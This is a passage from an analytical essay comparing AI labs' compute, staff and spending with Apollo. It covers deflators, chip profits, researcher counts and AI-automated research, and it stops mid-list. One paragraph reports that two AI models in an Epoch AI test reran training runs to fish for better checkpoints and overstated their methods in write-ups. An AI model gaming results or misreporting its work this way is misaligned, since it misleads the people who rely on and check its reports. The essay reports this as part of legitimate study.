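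The description fits a company's whole budget less well. Compute made up between a little under half and 70% of costs at the four companies, and at MiniMax and Anthropic much of the rest went to things other than staff. Cloud companies' capital expenditure is equipment-intensive almost by definition, since it excludes ordinary wages. It is a poor measure of how much labor went into the chips and buildings, and part of the price of the chips is their makers' profit.

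Compute is also becoming harder to separate from labor. OpenAI's researchers increasingly use coding agents, which are AI programs that write and test software. Epoch AI found that this usage, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. OpenAI pays for this work as compute, although people would once have done it.

### How many people, and how much compute for each?

OpenAI had 4,500 staff in March 2026 and Anthropic had 5,300 in September. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI are parts of much larger companies, whose total headcounts are a poor measure of how many people build frontier models.

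| | Compute spending per year | Staff | Compute per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | 4,500 | $3.6 million |
| OpenAI, 2026 plan | $50 billion | 8,000 | $6.3 million |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, annual rate | $39 billion | 5,300 | $7.4 million |

Each headcount comes from the end of the period or later, when the company was probably at its largest, so the figures per employee are likely too low. Compute per researcher must be higher than compute per employee if research uses at least half of the compute and employs fewer than half of the staff. For example, if a third of Anthropic's staff were researchers and half of its compute went to research, each researcher would have had about $11 million of compute a year.

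Apollo spent far less on equipment per worker than Anthropic does. NASA spent $14,200 per worker, or about $170,000 in 2025 dollars by The Planetary Society's conversion. If 60% of that was pay, about $68,000 went to everything else. Anthropic spends about 110 times as much per employee on compute alone.

That comparison is uneven because it counts contractors' employees for NASA but not for Anthropic. In fiscal 1965, NASA spent $152,000 for each member of its own staff, or $1.8 million in 2025 dollars. Anthropic's total costs in the third quarter came to $13.2 million per employee at an annual rate, about seven times as much. The ratio is nearly 80 if NASA's count includes contractors' employees.

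Higher pay explains most of the sevenfold gap that remains. NASA's account for running its centers, which covered salaries and some other costs, came to about $207,000 per employee in 2025 dollars, while Anthropic's staff cost about $1.28 million each. At NASA's rate, Anthropic's payroll would have paid for about 33,000 people, nearly as many as the 34,300 who worked for NASA itself in June 1965.

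## What do dollars measure, and what do they hide?

Dollars measure what buyers paid. A budget is therefore good evidence of how much a government or company would give up for a goal, but weaker evidence of how many people and machines worked toward it. The prices of labor, goods and computing have changed at such different rates since the 1960s that Apollo's cost in today's money can range from about $190 billion to $940 billion.

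### The case for counting money

An engineer's month, a ton of aluminum and an hour on a chip have no physical unit in common, but each has a price, so an accountant can add them up. The total also measures what others gave up. Taxpayers or other agencies could not use the money NASA spent on the lunar module, and when a lab rents a chip for $2 an hour, another customer would usually have paid nearly as much for it.

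A further argument comes from the way a careful buyer divides a budget. Suppose another $1 million of chips would give a lab 12 units of research progress, and another $1 million of staff would give it 8. Moving $1 million from staff to chips gains the lab 4 units at no cost. Each new chip adds less than the one before, because fewer people have to find uses for more chips. The lab stops moving money when

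Extra progress from one more researcher ÷ researcher's pay = extra progress from one more chip ÷ chip's rent

When a lab's last dollar yields the same return wherever the lab spends it, dollars are a fair unit for comparing a big payroll with a big computing bill.

The rule covers only the last dollar, though, since earlier dollars usually bought more progress. It also assumes that the lab can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. Anthropic evidently could not in 2026, when it paid extra for compute at short notice. NASA spent some of its money on speed to meet President Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing before the end of the decade, which added to the bill but not to the result.

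### Apollo in today's money

Converting Apollo's $25.8 billion into today's money requires a *deflator*, a price index used to remove the effect of rising prices. The most familiar is the consumer price index, which tracks the prices of what households buy. BGR's *How Much Did NASA's Apollo Program Actually Cost The US?* used it and got about $189 billion in 2025 dollars.

That figure is too low. It is roughly what one gets by treating all of Apollo's spending as 1973 dollars, although NASA spent most of the money earlier, when prices were lower. The index averaged 32.4 in 1966, 44.4 in 1973 and about 322 in 2025. Using 1966, the peak year, as the midpoint for the conversion gives about $255 billion in 2025 dollars. Dreier rebuilt Apollo's accounts year by year partly to avoid this problem.

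Dreier also thought consumer prices were the wrong way to adjust rocket spending for inflation. The Planetary Society's $309 billion for Apollo uses the NASA New Start Index to estimate what the agency would pay for the same program now. The Society's current figure of $338 billion comes from the 2025 edition of the same index. It is larger because it covers the whole lunar effort, which included Gemini and the robotic probes and cost $28 billion at the time. Figures in "today's dollars" also go out of date. In 2019 The Planetary Society put the lunar effort at $288 billion, and the estimate has risen since then mainly because prices have.

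Adjusting Apollo's cost for the rise in engineers' pay gives a result close to adjusting it for consumer prices. If a scientist or engineer on Apollo earned about $13,000 in 1965, as the earlier estimate of Apollo's payroll assumed, and the median American aerospace engineer earned about $135,000 in 2024, pay has risen about tenfold. Apollo would then have cost roughly $270 billion in 2024 dollars. This estimate is rough, and assuming a 1965 salary of $11,000 would raise it to about $320 billion.

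The largest figure is the amount that would take up the same share of the economy as Apollo did. Dreier calculated it as $655 billion in *Project Apollo 1960*, the spreadsheet behind the Society's figures. It appears beside amounts in 2024 dollars, but Dreier's note ties it to the 2020 economy. The GDP figures are consistent with that, since American GDP was about 26 times as large in 2020 as in 1966, and about 36 times as large in 2024. GDP has grown by a little over 40% since 2020, so the same share in 2025 would be about $940 billion.

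| Yardstick | Apollo's cost | Multiple of the original $25.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices, as if NASA had spent everything in 1973 | $189 billion | 7 |
| Consumer prices, from 1966 | about $255 billion | 10 |
| Engineers' pay, from 1965 | about $270 billion | 10 |
| NASA New Start Index | $309 billion | 12 |
| Share of GDP in 2025 | about $940 billion | 36 |

Nominal US GDP rose 37-fold from 1966 to 2025, while consumer prices rose about 10-fold. The rest of the growth came from a population 1.7 times as large and real output per person 2.2 times as high. Share of GDP is the right measure of national priority, meaning how much of what the country could produce went to the Moon, but not of the quantity of work, because a country with twice as many people doesn't need a rocket twice as large.

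The comparison depends on how Apollo's cost is measured. The $1.6 trillion invested in AI since 2013 is more than eight times Apollo's cost by BGR's figure, five times by NASA's index, and less than twice when both are measured as shares of GDP.

### Deflating by wages

By Dreier's figures, a loaf of bread cost 50 cents in 1961 and $3 in 2019, but it took a smaller share of household income in 2019. Over long periods, pay tends to rise faster than the prices of goods because workers produce more per hour. So a project that consisted mostly of working time becomes expensive to repeat, since it takes as many hours as before.

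Suppose two invented projects, Crew and Rack, each cost $1 billion in the 1960s. Crew spent 80% of its budget on wages and Rack spent 30%, and the rest went to machines. If pay has since risen twelvefold and machine prices eightfold, repeating Crew today would cost $11.2 billion, 22% more than the $9.2 billion for Rack. Converting all the spending with the wage index would put both at $12 billion, which is almost a third too high for Rack, so each kind of spending needs its own deflator.

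Adjusting Apollo's cost by wages instead of consumer prices makes little difference if the wage is an ordinary engineer's, since engineers' pay has only roughly kept up with consumer prices. But Anthropic's staff cost about $1.28 million each a year, nearly 100 times what an Apollo engineer earned. At that rate, Apollo cost about $2.5 trillion, more than everything invested in AI since 2013. This is absurd as a cost estimate, since NASA would never hire at that price, but it shows how much the answer depends on the choice of wage.

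### A price that falls

Compute has the opposite problem, because a dollar buys more of it over time. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing speed each year, so the price per operation falls by about 23% a year. They put the Nvidia H100 at 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar on 16-bit numbers, which implies a price of about $45,000 per chip, presumably including its share of the server. The table shows a company that spends the same $1 billion on chips every year while consumer prices rise 3% a year.

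| Year | Price of one H100's worth of speed | H100 equivalents bought | Budget deflated by consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $45,000 | 22,200 | $1.00 billion |
| 1 | $34,600 | 28,900 | $0.97 billion |
| 3 | $20,500 | 48,800 | $0.92 billion |
| 5 | $12,100 | 82,500 | $0.86 billion |

After five years the company's effort appears to have shrunk by 14%, although it buys 3.7 times as much computing power per year as it did at the start. A wage index would make the apparent decline steeper. A compute project gets cheaper to repeat as it ages. At the same rate, computing that cost $1 billion ten years ago would cost about $73 million today.

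The correct deflator for compute spending is the price of compute. Dividing a compute budget by the price per operation gives the number of operations, so the corrected figure measures compute rather than dollars.

The 1.3-fold trend is also a long-run average, so buyers may not get it in any particular year. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, plotted a steep fall in cost per unit of computing speed, but they dated each chip by its release. They also warned that memory is becoming a constraint, with two Korean firms making roughly 70% of the world's supply of the main type. Parekh (2026), in *‘Bigger than a Breadbox’ in AI. Capex, Gemini & DeepSeek. ARD #170*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that American import prices for computers, peripherals and chips were 20% higher in August 2026 than a year earlier. That category is much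 broader than AI chips, but if AI chip prices had risen as much, a constant budget would have bought 17% less computing that year, instead of the 30% more implied by the trend.

### Chips that last for years

Capital expenditure lands in a single year, so the better guide to annual effort is a chip's *rental cost*, meaning the cost of using it for that year. It has two parts:

Rental cost = interest on the chip's value + the value it loses during the year

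Owning a chip has an interest cost even if the owner didn't borrow to buy it, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. Chips also lose value quickly because newer ones do the same work for less. Suppose a $45,000 chip lasts four years, interest is 8%, and the chip's rent falls 23% a year to match the price of new chips.

| Year | Value at start | Interest | Loss of value | Rental cost | Capital expenditure |
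|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45,000 | $3,600 | $15,200 | $18,800 | $45,000 |
| 2 | $29,800 | $2,400 | $12,100 | $14,500 | $0 |
| 3 | $17,700 | $1,400 | $9,700 | $11,100 | $0 |
| 4 | $7,900 | $600 | $7,900 | $8,600 | $0 |

The rental cost in the first year is 42% of the purchase price. That is $2.15 an hour if the chip runs continuously, excluding electricity and the building. This is within the range of $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed.

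The same method works for a whole data center. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for servers and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. If the equipment follows the chip's pattern, and the building and power infrastructure last 20 years, the first year's rental cost is about $2.7 billion. Counting the full $8.2 billion as one year's effort would overstate that year's effort about threefold.

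Capital expenditure overstates a year's cost most when spending is growing fast. Van Nieuwerburgh put the combined capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at more than $400 billion in 2025 and projected more than $800 billion for 2026. Spreading each year's purchases evenly over four years, as Berg and Ho did for Nvidia's chips, gives a 2026 cost of about $500 billion at most, before interest: $200 billion for that year's purchases, about $100 billion for 2025's, and at most $100 billion for each of the two years before, when the companies spent less. The total would be lower if buildings were spread over longer lives. If the companies stopped buying in 2027, their capital expenditure would drop to zero while most of their chips kept running.

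This problem mostly affects industry totals. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their annual bills are already close to a rental cost. Apollo's spending also matched its use of resources fairly well, because each mission used up most of its flight hardware. The launch pads were an exception, but construction was a small part of the cost.

### Profits inside the price

Part of what AI companies pay for chips is profit. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on $115.8 billion of revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. That is 56 cents of profit per dollar of revenue, after Nvidia paid its engineers, manufacturers and taxes.

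Some profit is a real cost of making chips, because investors would not have funded Nvidia without expecting a return. But they would have settled for much less than 56%. The rest is a transfer from Nvidia's customers to its shareholders, which pays for no additional engineers or chips. Nvidia receives roughly $35 billion for a one-gigawatt data center. At the November margin, about $20 billion of that would be profit, equal to more than a third of the data center's total cost.

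Memory makers and chip manufacturers also profit from what they sell to Nvidia, and cloud companies profit from renting out the finished servers. Soto and colleagues note that the prices AI companies charge their customers include a markup on top of computing and memory costs.

Apollo's prices contained less profit than Nvidia's do. Most of Apollo's large contracts repaid the contractor's costs and added a fee. For research and development, federal law limited that fee to 15% of the estimated cost. If a contractor met its estimate, its fee was therefore at most about 13 cents of each dollar it received, though its suppliers also made profits. If Nvidia's margin fell to 13%, a data center with $35 billion of Nvidia's equipment would cost about $17 billion less and do the same work.

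Whether to remove these profits depends on what the measure is for. They belong in a measure of how much a company wants to build AGI, because a company that pays $45,000 for a chip has given up the full $45,000. A forecaster estimating the work and materials going into AGI should remove the excess profit, because a price rise caused by scarcity does not speed up research.

### Does scarce talent raise the same problem?

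Dollars can overstate research effort when pay rises. If two labs bid against each other for the same researcher and triple the researcher's pay, the world gets no more research hours. Economists call pay above what would keep someone in a job *economic rent*. The whole salary is a real cost to a single lab, since a rival would pay nearly as much, but the real cost to the industry is only what the researcher could have produced or earned outside AI.

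High pay, unlike high chip prices, may reflect how much a researcher contributes, since someone who directs several million dollars of computing a year can waste much of it or use it well. An hour from a better researcher is worth more to a lab, and dollars capture some of that difference. High pay also draws people from finance, physics and other fields, though training a researcher takes years.

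In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill of $9.9 billion was about six times its employee compensation. A rough calculation can remove chip profits from the first figure and the pay premium for AI work from the second. If 60% of the compute bill pays for chips and 56% of that is profit, removing that profit leaves about $6.5 billion. If the average employee could earn $400,000 a year outside AI, the 5,300 employees would have cost about $0.5 billion for the quarter at that pay. The ratio rises to about 12 to 1, so high chip prices don't explain why Anthropic's spending is so heavy on compute. The true ratio may be higher, because Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, on which Nvidia earns nothing.

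### Shares of GDP

Comparing projects by share of GDP avoids choosing a deflator, because each year's spending is divided by that year's GDP. Berg and Ho used this method to ask how much compute a government AI project could buy. They put the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year and NASA at 0.8% at the height of Apollo. The same shares of today's GDP would be about $122 billion and $244 billion.

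The 0.8% covers all of NASA. If three-fifths of that went to Apollo and related programs, they took about 0.5% of GDP, equivalent to roughly $145 billion today. OpenAI's 2025 spending was about four-fifths of Apollo's peak when adjusted with NASA's price index, but less than a quarter of that peak as a share of GDP.

Berg and Ho then imagined spending $244 billion a year for three years. After allowing for costs other than hardware, they calculated that the chips could perform a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. That result depends heavily on falling prices. The same annual budget buys 25% of the total computing power in the first year and 42% in the third. A constant share of GDP also buys more compute each year.

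They also noted in 2025 that their hypothetical government budget was about what companies were on course to spend on Nvidia hardware in the United States. Private spending has since passed that budget. The five big technology companies' capital expenditure in 2026 is on course to be more than three times as large, though not all of it is for AI or in the United States.

Van Nieuwerburgh makes the largest comparison in a September 2026 paper, which the Brookings Institution published but which represents only the author's views. It projects spending of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year. That money would complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032 and pay for part of another 118 gigawatts due later. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) and Parekh relayed some of the historical shares.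 A March draft by Van Nieuwerburgh gave earlier estimates.

| Investment boom | March 2026 draft | September 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8% | 3.63% |
| Railroads | 2.4% | 2.24% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% | a bit over 1% |
| Electrification | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Telecom and fiber | 0.8% | 1.10% |

AI is the largest in both versions, but the historical figures changed a lot in six months. The electrification estimate fell by half, and the railroad period changed from 1865–1890 to 1870–1890. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings in October that the historical estimates were calculated on different bases, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. Including them would bring the railroad figure closer to AI's, which covers chips as well as buildings.

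The AI figure is also a scenario, and measured investment is much smaller so far. Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* put AI investment at about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026. That estimate covers data center construction, networking equipment and the amount by which spending on computers exceeded its earlier trend. Goldman Sachs, quoted by Parekh, expected close to 2% for the year. The estimates differ partly because the national accounts don't list AI separately.

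A share of GDP measured this way still counts capital expenditure and suppliers' profits, and it covers every use of the data centers. The five leading developers probably used about a fifth of the world's AI compute for research at the end of 2025. If that share applied to Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, about 0.7% of GDP would go to frontier AI research. That is slightly less than NASA's share at the height of Apollo, whereas the full projection is four or five times NASA's share. The developers' share of compute is growing, so the true figure for research could be higher.

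## Are researcher-years a better measure?

Counting researcher-years avoids the choice of price index that made Apollo's cost in today's money so uncertain, because a year of an engineer's work is as long now as it was in 1965. It also fits the usual economic account of where progress comes from. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that growth "arises from people creating ideas". If so, the number of people looking for ideas is the obvious thing to measure.

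A headcount is a fairly good measure of the effort behind Apollo, since about three-fifths of the money went to paying people, but it works badly for an AI company because it leaves out compute, the company's largest cost. Economists have a standard way to include equipment in a count of researchers, but for AI most of the resulting count represents equipment rather than people.

### Converting a budget into researchers

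Bloom and colleagues treat progress as a product:

Rate of improvement = research productivity × number of researchers

The rate of improvement is a percentage, such as the 35% a year by which the number of transistors on a chip has grown since 1971. Dividing it by the number of researchers gives research productivity. But the available data are often research budgets, not counts of researchers, so Bloom and colleagues convert one into the other:

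Effective researchers = research spending ÷ average pay of a skilled worker

One way to count effective researchers is to divide research spending by the average income of American men with a college degree. A company that spends $100 million on research when such a worker earns $100,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if it employs 300 people in an expensive laboratory. The result is the number of people the money could have hired. As the OECD points out, it is not a headcount, because research budgets also buy equipment and materials.

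Dividing spending by pay gives less weight to less able researchers, provided they earn less. It also keeps the measure steady for a fixed team when wages rise faster than prices, whereas dividing by a price index would show effort growing although nobody had joined.

By this method, the number of effective researchers working on semiconductors rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014 while chip density grew at a steady rate, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Research effort across the American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s.

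The number of effective researchers can far exceed the number of real ones when most of a research budget goes to equipment, as at Anthropic. The company's compute cost about $39 billion a year at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, and a third of the 5,300 staff were researchers, the research budget would be about $22 billion, made up of $19.7 billion of compute and $2.3 billion of pay. Dividing that budget by $135,000, roughly what an American aerospace engineer earns, gives 163,000 effective researchers, compared with about 1,800 real ones.

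Rented computers account for 146,000 of the effective researchers. Most of the rest aren't actual people either, because each Anthropic researcher counts as more than nine when staff cost over nine times as much as the engineer. Dividing the same spending by Anthropic's average staff cost of $1.28 million would give about 17,000 effective researchers. The choice of wage matters here as much as the choice of price index did for Apollo.

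These imaginary researchers represent the skilled work that the same money could have bought elsewhere. Apollo cost about $3.6 billion in fiscal 1966, NASA's peak year, if three-fifths of the agency's spending went to it. At $13,000 an engineer, that is 274,000 effective researchers, so Anthropic's research in 2026 was more than half the size of Apollo at its peak. But this is still a comparison of spending, adjusted by engineers' pay instead of a price index.

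Falling chip prices distort this measure too. Bloom and colleagues derive their formula from an economy with a single good, so laboratory equipment has the same price as everything else. If a lab kept its compute budget constant while wages rose, it would count as having fewer effective researchers each year, even though falling prices let it buy more computing.

### Who belongs in the count?

Counting real people instead requires a rule about whom to include. NASA counted people as scientists and engineers if their jobs required a four-year degree, which left out machinists and assemblers, even though no rocket could have flown without them. Under NASA's rule, most software engineers at AI companies would probably count, including those who do no research, such as someone who maintains a chatbot's payments page.

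Sales staff are easier to exclude. They bring in revenue that pays for chips, but Congress funded Apollo, and nobody counts its staff as part of the Moon program.

Chip designers and factory workers are the hardest to count. A technician in a chip factory contributes to an AI model much as a cable maker contributed to the Saturn V, and NASA counted makers of materials and supplies. But chip firms have many customers, so only part of their workforce belongs in the total.

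Bloom and colleagues faced a similar problem with Intel. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% by 2010, so in one version of the calculation they scaled each firm's research budget by the semiconductor share of its patents. Their estimate of growth in research effort ranged from 8-fold under their narrowest definition of the industry to 26-fold under the broadest. For Intel alone, which had done only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, it was 347-fold. OpenAI's hiring is likewise a poor guide to the whole field, because a researcher who moves there from a rival adds nothing to the field's total.

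The firm numbers for AI are the 4,500 staff that the Financial Times reported for OpenAI and the 5,300 in Anthropic's filing. The share of them who are researchers is a guess, taken here as a third to two-thirds.

Labor at suppliers has to be estimated from spending. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and adding Anthropic's spending brings the total to $89 billion a year. If half of that goes to research and a third of the research bill is chip profit, in line with the earlier rough calculation, about $30 billion remains. If a quarter to a half of the remainder pays wages averaging $100,000, it supports 74,000 to 147,000 person-years at chip designers, factories, builders and cloud firms.

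The table takes three-fifths of NASA's June 1965 counts as Apollo's share.

| Who counts | Apollo, 1965 | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Apollo's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers on the payroll | 8,100 | 3,300–6,500 | 1.2 to 2.5 times |
| Everyone on the payroll | 21,000 | 9,800 | 2 times |
| Everyone, with suppliers | 247,000 | 84,000–157,000 | 1.6 to 3 times |
| Apollo with suppliers, AI without | 247,000 | 9,800 | 25 times |

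The last row is the usual comparison in the press, but it counts suppliers on only one side. In the other rows, Apollo leads by at most a factor of three. NASA's contractors employed most of Apollo's engineers, and counting them raises the narrow figure for Apollo from 8,100 to about 52,000. A fair comparison would then have to include the engineers who design AI chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic used a little under half of the compute of the five largest frontier developers at the end of 2025. If staff and spending scale with compute, all five would have about twice as many people as the table shows, making them roughly as large as Apollo. The supplier estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two because it depends on a guess about how much of a chip's price ends up as wages.

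### Twice the people, less than twice the progress

Apollo's contractors worked to one plan. The five AI developers compete, keep many of their results secret and presumably repeat one another's experiments. Even inside one company, a second thousand researchers would partly try what the first thousand had already tried. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes", and AI researchers often call it the parallelization penalty. The usual formula is

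Progress per year = constant × (number of researchers)^λ

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 there is no penalty.

| λ | Progress after doubling the researchers | Researchers needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times |

Nobody knows the right value of λ. Bloom and colleagues used 1 in their main results and 0.75 as a check, and they noted that some economists have considered values above 1, since researchers also help each other. They also argued that spending already accounts for one cause of the penalty, declining talent, because if a field hires its best people first, later recruits earn less and add less to the total. An analyst who starts from pay should therefore use λ only to adjust for duplication, to avoid counting the decline in talent twice.

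The duplication penalty is probably larger when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, as Bloom and colleagues expected. AI companies are close to the first case. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year in the period that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) used for calibration. At λ = 0.75, that growth increases research input 1.9-fold.

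A total in researcher-years doesn't reflect this penalty. A thousand people working for one year and a hundred working for ten both supply 1,000 researcher-years. With λ = 0.75, and if ideas don't get harder to find along the way, the smaller team makes about 1.8 times as much total progress. Apollo's roughly 420,000 years of scientific and engineering work would probably have produced more progress with a later deadline.

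Headcounts also treat researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, and the same doubt applies to counting copies of an AI system.

### Software as research staff

AI systems now write code, run experiments and analyze results at the companies that make them. It is unclear whether this makes them researchers. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see AI's growing role as evidence that fully automated research is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Compilers also save programmers a great deal of work, but they are not counted as staff.

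Tadepalli offers a way to count AI research labor without treating it as identical to human labor. In this model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Compute running AI systems supplies labor on those tasks, in units chosen so that one unit equals one researcher. People do everything else. The tasks are complements, meaning that a great deal of one cannot make up for a lack of another, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. With Tadepalli's main setting for how easily tasks replace each other, the most that a team can achieve, however much compute it has, is

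Maximum research input = human researchers ÷ (1 − share of work AI can do)^2.56

The table applies the full formula to a lab with 1,000 human researchers. Each entry is the number of human researchers who would supply the same research input without AI.

| Share of research work AI can do | Compute equal to 9,000 researchers | Compute equal to 90,000 researchers | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
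| 20% | 1,700 | 1,760 | 1,770 |
| 50% | 4,200 | 5,400 | 5,900 |
| 80% | 9,200 | 31,000 | 62,000 |

A lab with 1,000 people and 9,000 AI researchers has the equivalent of 10,000 human researchers only if AI can do at least 90% of the work. If AI can do half the work, the team is equivalent to 4,200, and ten times as much compute would raise that by less than a third. A count of AI researchers therefore means little unless we also know what share of the work they can do.

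That share is hard to observe. Epoch AI has listed over sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic staff sorted the company's model research into 378 categories, weighted by the time people spend on each, but published only totals. To estimate how fast the share is rising, Tadepalli instead uses the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work.

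Tadepalli then asks whether progress could keep speeding up with no added people or compute. For that, AI's output per unit of compute must grow faster than research input has been growing, and the share of work AI can do must rise fast enough. On the main estimates, the first condition barely holds, since output per unit of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year and research input about 2.4-fold, a ratio of 1.07 between their logarithmic growth rates. The second seems to hold comfortably. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions held in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of runaway progress.

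The ratio of 1.07 depends on measuring research input by staff. OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 people in 2026, and at that slower rate the ratio would be about 1.6. If AI labor already counts as input and the total grows threefold a year, the ratio falls to about 0.84, and progress would eventually slow. The model also covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it doesn't account for shortages of compute for their experiments.

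### How much of the research does AI do?

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether AI can do a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers gave two AI models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked for a new training method. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, or 35% on a generous reading. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

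Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the methods look better and newer than they were, so a person had to check everything. If checking a researcher's work takes up a colleague's time, that researcher adds less than one researcher to the team. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that probably had the human paper in its training data, scored higher but still fell short of the original.

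This was one method in one area of research, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. AI seems much better at building things than at deciding what is worth building, which fits Tadepalli's division of tasks.

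Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and said people were still involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives Google DeepMind figures showing that AI had completed 91.3% of code changes by September. Only 11.9% counted as fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. People had to steer, correct or rewrite the other 88.1%.

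The 88% figure does not mean that people do 88% of the work, because it groups changes that took an engineer three short instructions with changes the engineer mostly rewrote. It is also a percentage of changes, whereas Tadepalli's share is a percentage of working time, and researchers spend much of their time choosing and interpreting experiments.

Chip density grew at a constant rate while the research behind it grew 18-fold. Steady progress in AI therefore doesn't prove that AI contributes little, since AI labor could likewise be making up for ideas that get harder to find. This may explain why Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, could call AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported in November.

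The newest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times their earlier pace since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models, and that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

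That result can be expressed as an increase in researchers. If AI supplied 80% of the speedup, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without it, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6. With λ = 0.75, a gain that large takes 1.9 times the research input, as though the company had nearly doubled its research staff. It takes 1.6 times the input with λ = 1 and 2.6 times with λ = 0.5. In Tadepalli's model, AI would have to be able to do at least 22% of the research work to produce a 1.9-fold increase.

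Such a conversion infers effort from progress. If Anthropic's researchers had a lucky year, the calculation would attribute the extra progress to AI staff that didn't exist. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) avoids this by treating AI usage as an input and comparing it with the cost of human labor. But spending on AI labor is also a flawed measure. If OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents kept doubling every month, it would rise about 4,000-fold in a year, and reruns like Fable 5's would add as much to the bill as useful experiments.

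## Is effective compute a measure of effort or of progress?

Effective compute is a better measure of progress than of effort. It is the amount of computing developers use multiplied by the efficiency of their methods. The computing is an input, while the efficiency is mostly a result of earlier research. Forecasters still use effective compute widely, and the amount of computing alone avoids some of the problems with measuring effort in dollars or headcounts.

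### The case for counting operations

A headcount leaves out compute, AI companies' largest purchase, and a dollar total shifts with the price of chips. A count of arithmetic operations has neither problem, because it measures compute directly and a multiplication is the same in 2026 as it was in 2019. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would need about two months to do that many at top speed on 16-bit numbers, and longer in practice. The size of the numbers has to be stated with the count, since the same chips do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit ones.

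Compute also predicts results. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many tests into one scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a regression of that index on training compute implies that ten times the compute goes with about 15 more points, and twice the compute with about 4.5. This relationship has roughly held across many orders of magnitude. Some of the gain may come from better methods, because the models with the most compute also tend to be the newest. By contrast, the effect of doubling the number of researchers is still unknown.

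### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

The formula for effective compute is short:

Effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A method that needs half the compute is therefore twice as efficient. In principle, the estimate takes four steps:

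1. Choose a measure of performance. For language models this is usually *pretraining loss*, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next in a text, and falls as the model improves.
2. Fix a level of it, such as the loss of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019.
3. Find how much compute the best method of each year needs to reach that level.
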